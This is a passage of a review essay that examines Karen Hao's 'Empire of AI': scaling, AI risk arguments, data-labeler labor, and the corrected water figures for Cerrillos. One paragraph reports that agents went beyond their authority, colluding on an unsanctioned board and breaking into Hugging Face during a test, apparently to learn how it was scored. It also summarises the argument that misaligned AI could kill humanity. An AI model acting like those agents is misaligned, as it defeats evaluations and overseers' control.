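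The best recent evidence helps both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, which was less than outsiders had typically estimated. Progress has therefore depended less on ever-larger training runs than many people assumed. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

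Algorithms and scale are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A laboratory that only trained small models might never learn that such a technique was worth using.

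Whether scaling is necessary depends on the goal. Te Hiku Media did not need it to transcribe Māori. A company that wants the strongest general-purpose model probably needs a lot of computing power, even if algorithms now account for more of its progress. Hao says people could have the benefits of AI "without any of the costs" by designing different systems, but this is true only of some benefits. The startup that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture relied on a model from one of the companies she calls empires. More efficient training might not mean fewer data centers, because companies also need computing power to serve their users.

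### The fear of losing control

Hao told KQED that there was "no scientific evidence" that AI would go rogue, and that the real danger was the concentration of economic and political power in a few companies. She thinks fear of rogue AI is part of the imperial story, because companies use it to argue that they must control the technology before someone worse does.

In the same interview, she said doomers believe that AI could become conscious and therefore kill everyone. Their main argument doesn't require AI to be conscious or malicious. As Asterisk's *More Was Possible* summarizes it, an AI would end up with distorted versions of the values its developers tried to give it, and keeping humans alive would not be the most efficient way to get what it wanted.

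For years this argument had little direct evidence behind it. Skeptics inside the industry also raised this objection, including Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the three were unreasonably insisting on empirical evidence alone.

By August 2026 there was some evidence. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It found that agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that hundreds had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. This falls far short of human extinction, but the agents did act together in ways nobody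 had authorized, so Hao's earlier statement that there is no evidence needs revising.

Many risk researchers also want to restrict the companies, which is hard to explain if their fears only serve corporate expansion. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests a 15 percent cap, with independent auditors to check how companies use their computers. It estimates that this would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave up $2 million so he could speak about the risks, according to The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026).

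Hao's argument is stronger on how the fear has been used. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with AGI, and the result was another company racing to build it. This history is a good reason to distrust a laboratory that offers itself as the solution, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. The two concerns also overlap. The limits Westover and Sheffield propose would exempt the work of giving outsiders access to models, partly because that work spreads power.

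### What the word "empire" adds

Critics could accept most of Hao's reporting and still question her use of the word "empire". Dessewffy wonders whether she has found a new form of empire or given a familiar kind of digital capitalism a more dramatic name. He argues that the AI industry did not create inequality but in some cases made it worse. For a Venezuelan in a collapsing economy, data labeling could be both exploitative and a means of survival. Even favorable reviewers found the thesis unevenly developed. Deck called it compellingly argued but said Hao often left it in the background while she returned to events at OpenAI's offices.

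Hao replies that profit alone does not explain the industry, and that one also has to understand the belief in AGI. She defines colonialism as "the fusion of capital and ideology". Ideology is the most useful part of the comparison, because it helps explain why idealistic researchers joined a project that needed enormous resources, and why OpenAI's leaders could regard each compromise as a service to the mission. Ordinary theories of monopoly would explain the cheap labor and the demand for data, but they explain less about the sense of mission.

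Hao also compares AI companies with the British East India Company, which began as a trading business, gained political power in India with the Crown's support, and ruled there until the British state took over. She sees a similar alliance between Silicon Valley and Washington, with each using the other to expand. Dessewffy calls this the book's only explicit historical parallel, and a sketchy one. The comparison identifies a real risk, but unlike the East India Company, no AI company governs a territory or commands an army.

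Hao now puts less emphasis on the differences she listed in 2022. When The Intercept asked her in January 2026 how the AI companies differed from the old empires, she described the four parallels instead, and later agreed that the main difference was speed. But in the same interview she said protests had blocked more than $60 billion in data center projects. Colonized people also resisted, but they rarely had courts, elections and a free press to help them. The word "empire" can make the companies look harder to stop than her own examples suggest.

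In June 2026, Hao still called the parallels between AI companies and empires striking, according to New Statesman's *No Mr Blair, AI will not save us* (2026). In August she told Mahale, in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability*, that "the only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local". She wants to reduce AI companies to ordinary businesses, not abolish them, through stronger labor protections, more openness about training data, independent research and public pressure. She has also helped create the AI Resist List, which documents grassroots campaigns around the world.

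Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* called Hao's plan "a little rudimentary", but a good start. Dessewffy makes a more serious objection. If the companies are as powerful as Hao says, good intentions and new rules will not easily make them give up that power, and independent researchers will stay marginal as long as they cannot compete with the companies' resources.

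## Labor, energy and water: the evidence and the corrected error

Hao's charge that AI companies exploit poorer countries relies heavily on her reporting from Kenya, Venezuela and Chile. The labor cases have held up well. Her most striking claim about water was wrong by a factor of a thousand, and she has corrected it.

### Labeling data for AI

To help train self-driving cars, data labelers mark the road lines, vehicles, pedestrians and trees in each frame of video. Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández explained in MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) that German carmakers put billions into the technology because they feared falling behind Tesla and Uber, and that their demand turned labeling into a large industry.

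Chatbots needed a more disturbing kind of labeling. GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training text by hand. OpenAI instead trained a second model to detect harmful text, using examples of hate speech, violence and sexual abuse that workers had labeled. OpenAI then built this detector into ChatGPT, where it could block a harmful answer before the user saw it.

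*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) first reported who had done this work. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Nairobi. Some described child sexual abuse, murder and torture. About three dozen people worked on the project and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their labor. Three of them said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift.

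Sama disputed much of this. It said the workload was 70 passages a shift, the pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and the $12.50 also covered benefits, supervisors and other costs. But Perrigo had seen payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and Sama would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. All four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally and that counseling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

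Sama ended all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said it did so because OpenAI had asked it to collect images in some illegal categories.

For *The Human Toll of Making ChatGPT Safe for Users* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023), Hao traveled to Kenya and interviewed workers who had checked the labels. One of the workers in her book, Mophat Okinyi, was on the sexual content team. Hao told Hendrix that OpenAI had also prompted its own models to write horrific scenarios, to give the workers a wider range of examples to label. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Okinyi said, "Making it safe destroyed my family." He described insomnia, depression and panic attacks, and said his wife had left him.

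These accounts agree, but they may not be independent, because Perrigo's anonymous sources may include people Hao later interviewed. The workload is also uncertain. Hendrix gives Okinyi's quota as 15,000 items a month, or nearly 700 per working day, which is far more than Perrigo's sources reported. The difference may be because checking other people's labels was faster than labeling from scratch.

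In Venezuela, the main problem was how the platforms treated workers. The economy collapsed just as demand for data labeling grew rapidly, and many educated Venezuelans with internet access signed up. By mid-2018, about 200,000 had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, where they made up three-quarters of the workforce.

Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who had trained as an oil engineer, joined a platform called Appen as a student. She later moved to Colombia, fell ill with diabetes and began labeling data full time. At first she averaged $70 a week. As more people joined, work became scarce, and in some weeks she made only $6 to $8, below the $10 minimum for a withdrawal. At other times a good task brought her $300 in a few hours. She might have only seconds to claim one, so she kept an alarm on at night and went for walks only at weekends. Appen once suspended her for "dishonest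 answers". It admitted the mistake but took months to restore her account.

Scale AI recruited Venezuelans to its platform, Remotasks, and offered some of them a program with minimum hourly wages and bonuses. Within months it stopped paying for more than 60 hours a week. It cut the bonuses in early 2021 and closed the program that April. Many workers said they never received their last payment, though Scale said its records showed none outstanding. Hernández tried the platform and earned 11 cents in two hours. Those two hours included a tutorial, so this isn't a typical wage, but Scale's own average for Venezuela was only a little over 90 cents an hour.

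### Are these jobs better than the alternatives?

Mike Volpi, an investor in Scale, argued in 2019 that labeling data in an air-conditioned internet café was a better job than pulling a rickshaw. Fuentes's experience partly supports him. She earned about as much from Appen as she had at a call center, could rest at home when she was ill, and said she had survived because of the platform. Appen said it paid above the minimum wage and hoped to be "a light for Venezuelans during the crisis".

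The argument is weaker for Kenya. The most junior labelers could take home as little as $1.32 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. The real gap may be smaller because the first figure is after tax, but the labelers also had to read descriptions of child abuse.

A lack of better jobs doesn't excuse cutting pay after a recruitment drive or suspending people by mistake. When labelers in North Africa resisted a pay cut of more than a third, Scale threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests". A platform could stop doing these things and still pay local rates. Hao and Hernández also found companies that advertised better conditions, but some cut wages during the pandemic because clients could buy the same work for less elsewhere.

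Hao also told Hendrix that OpenAI had a "purely ideological" reason for paying its researchers millions of dollars and Okinyi about $2 an hour, which I find less convincing. Ordinary economics explains a lot of that gap. Appen ties its rates to local minimum wages, and tasks became scarcer when more Venezuelans competed for them. This doesn't make the pay fair, but a company with no ideology might have offered the same.

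More recent accounts describe similar problems. In BehanBox's *Data work under big tech is a form of modern slavery* (2026), a data worker says the pay was very good before more people joined. The worker describes the work as unpredictable, with sometimes "devastating content", and says the skills are of no use elsewhere. Joan Kinyua, who founded Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute that technology companies treat the work as temporary to justify poor conditions. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, cited by Democracy Now!, estimates that more than 160 million people do data work. The testimony suggests that the problems Hao reported have persisted beyond the industry's early years, but it comes mostly from campaigners and doesn't establish what a typical labeler earns.

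### The Cerrillos calculation

In 2019, Google filed plans for a $200 million data center in Cerrillos, a municipality in greater Santiago. Chile was then nine years into a severe drought. The country had privatized most of its water under military rule, but Cerrillos still had a public supply. MOSACAT, a local group of water activists, read the 347-page filing and found that the data center could use 169 liters of drinking water a second.

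In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that the data center would use "more than one thousand times" the water consumed by the roughly 88,000 residents of Cerrillos. She calculated that at 169 liters a second, it would use 5,329,584,000 liters in a year. She divided this by 5,097,946 liters, which she took to be the residents' total use in 2019, and got 1,045.

The second number came from SMAPA, the municipal water service, in reply to a freedom of information request. It was actually in cubic meters, or units of 1,000 liters. The residents had used about 5.1 billion liters, so the correct ratio is 1.045. At its permitted maximum, the data center would have used slightly more water than they did.

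Dividing by the population shows the mistake. The old figure works out to about 0.16 liters per resident per day, which is not enough to survive on. The corrected figure works out to about 159 liters.

Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, made this check in November 2025. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025) also cites a local government document that gives the whole SMAPA system's 2019 supply as 54,148,639 cubic meters for about 650,000 people. Cerrillos accounts for roughly a tenth of that, or 5.4 million cubic meters, which almost matches the number Hao had read as liters.

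Hao told Masley in the comments under his post that the figures had seemed strange to her before publication, so a Chilean colleague had asked SMAPA whether it had confused liters with cubic meters. SMAPA never answered. Hao's team then asked Chilean journalists and organizations that had followed the story, who corroborated the number, and she used it. They may have been relying on the same figures. Her suspicion about the units was correct, and she could have confirmed it with simple arithmetic.

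The two also disagreed about whether the document gave units, with Masley saying it didn't and Hao saying it labeled the numbers as liters. Her translation may explain this, because SMAPA's reply repeats the request for "total liters" and then simply lists "amounts".

By then Hao had repeated the claim in interviews, including the one with Hendrix. Hao (2025) thanked Masley and took full responsibility in the correction she published on 17 December. In the new sentence, she writes that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Masley praised her for engaging with him and fixing the two main errors he had found.

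### Permitted maximum or likely use

Masley originally called the figure 4,500 times too high. The wrong unit accounts for a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from a disagreement over whether to count the most water Google could draw or the amount it would probably use, and the correction did not settle it.

He argues that companies apply for enough water to cover the worst case, with every server running in the hottest weather. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw the same maximum but used about a fifth of it. He therefore estimated that the Chilean site would use about a million gallons (3.8 million liters) a day and raise demand on the municipal system by 3 percent.

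His own arithmetic contains a smaller error. At 3.8 million liters a day, the yearly total is 1.387 billion liters, not the 1.767 billion he gives, and the increase is 2.6 percent. He had also rounded up the daily figure, and using exactly a fifth of the permit would make the increase 2 percent.

| Assumed use | Liters per year | Compared with Cerrillos residents' use | Share of the municipal system's supply |
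|---|---|---|---|
| Full permitted amount | 5.33 billion | 1.05 times | 9.8% |
| 3.8 million liters a day | 1.39 billion | 0.27 times | 2.6% |
| One-fifth of the permit | 1.07 billion | 0.21 times | 2.0% |

The choice of comparison matters almost as much as the estimate. Hao compares the data center with the homes in one municipality, and Masley compares it with all the homes and businesses that share the supply.

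Hao gives two reasons for keeping the maximum. Researchers have not agreed on how much to discount such figures, so she thinks choosing a discount would be speculation. Companies can also ask for more water later. Amazon asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the limit at three existing data centers by 48 percent, citing rising temperatures.

Masley's estimate is probably closer to what Google would have used in a normal year, though one site in Oregon is weak evidence. He argues that The Dalles is hotter than Cerrillos, but he seems to have compared an average afternoon high in Oregon with a 24-hour average in Chile. Hao's "could use" is literally true, but in the previous sentence of the book she wrote that Google "planned to use" 169 liters a second, and in neither sentence did she tell readers that this was the maximum. Saying so would have answered most of Masley's objection.

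Outsiders often have no better number to work with. WIRED (2025) reports that an Oregon city spent months in 2022 fighting a newspaper to keep a Google data center's water use secret, and that Google began publishing such figures only afterward.

In a similar case in Uruguay, the environment ministry refused to say how much water a planned Google data center would need. Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, sued for the figure and won in March 2023. It was two million gallons a day, as much as 55,000 people use. Soon afterward, drought left much of Montevideo with salty tap water, and thousands of people protested against Google and other industries. Masley objects that Hao gives readers no sense of scale. The city's system supplies about 132 million gallons a day, so the full amount would have been 1.5 percent of the supply, and he guesses that actual use would have been 0.3 percent. But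 without the lawsuit, nobody outside the ministry and Google could have calculated these percentages. Google later switched to waterless cooling and cut the project to a third of its size, and BNamericas' *Uruguay approves reformulated Google datacenter project* reports that the government accepted the new version.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao's second correction concerns the book's claim that global AI demand could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Her source, the University of California, Riverside study *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, projects that AI will withdraw that amount, which it gives as 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters. Withdrawal includes water that later returns to its source, while consumption counts only water that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. The study projects consumption of 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters, about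 a tenth as much.

The gap is so large because the study also counts water drawn by the power plants that supply data centers. Many of these plants draw a lot of water for cooling and return most of it. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who has studied data centers' water use, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks this off-site water should not count, because people rarely count it for other industries.

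The original passage was also misleading about drinking water, which it stressed just before giving the total. Masley estimates that only about 3 percent of that total would be drinkable, although another calculation in his post implies half that share.

Hao now writes that AI could "use" this much "predominantly fresh" water, compares it with withdrawals in the United Kingdom, and explains that some of it goes to generating electricity. The paragraph is accurate but omits the consumption figure, which would be a better indicator of lasting shortages. The distinction between withdrawal and consumption matters less for a place like Cerrillos, where the worry was about water for the data center's own cooling, some of which would evaporate.

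### What happened to the Cerrillos project

Google received an initial permit in early 2020. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed it, according to Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024). The court found that the state's environmental agency had poorly assessed the effects on the Santiago aquifer, La Tercera (2024) reported, and it ordered a new review that took climate change into account. The court's decision does not depend on Hao's mistaken comparison. In September 2024 Google told CBS News that it would start over and change the cooling system.

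By late 2025 the project seemed to be over, but Google has since revived it. Roa Núñez's *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (2026) reports that Chile loosened its rules, partly by raising the amount of fuel a site could store before it needed an environmental assessment. Civil society groups complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that the government had tailored the changes to data centers. They also asked the environmental agency to require an assessment anyway, according to BioBioChile's *Google busca revivir Data Center en Cerrillos y organizaciones recurren al SEA* (2026). OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that in October the agency decided Google didn't need one because the site's 44 diesel engines would serve only as backup.

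Belaich reported the same month, in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (2026), that Google was replacing water cooling with air cooling. The activists seem to have won the argument over cooling water, but Google may still build the data center. In November the activists told a regional council committee that they now feared noise, heat and diesel leaks into the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026).

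### Electricity, and which claims stand

Cooling data centers without water usually takes more electricity. Hao's claims about electricity have held up better than her claims about water. In 2025, citing the consulting firm McKinsey, she said that within five years data centers would need additional energy equal to two to six times what California uses in a year. The International Energy Agency has since published lower but still very large figures. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). The agency expects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026).

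That is a rise of about 515 terawatt-hours. California uses roughly 250 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so if McKinsey meant electricity, the agency's projection falls near the bottom of the range Hao quoted. The agency also says that slow grid connections and shortages of chips and power equipment are limiting growth, and that companies won't build everything they have planned. Hao was right that AI is driving a very large increase in demand, but the upper end of the range she quoted now looks unlikely.

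In the same interview, she said that data centers can run only on fresh water, which is too strong. Amazon, Meta and Apple increasingly cool theirs with treated wastewater, according to WIRED.

Her argument about location is stronger. She cites a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of new data centers were going to places short of water. Masley answers that a data center in a dry place may still use little water. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, data centers account for 0.12 percent of water use and golf courses for 3.8 percent. But a county average can hide a local problem. In one month of GPT-4's training, Microsoft's data centers in Iowa used 6 percent of their water district's supply, though Masley points out that 14 acres of corn would need as much. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that data centers' water use was not a nationwide crisis in the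 near term but would be "a big problem" in places already under water stress. Hao's water argument therefore supports examining each site before building much better than it supports a claim about AI's total use.
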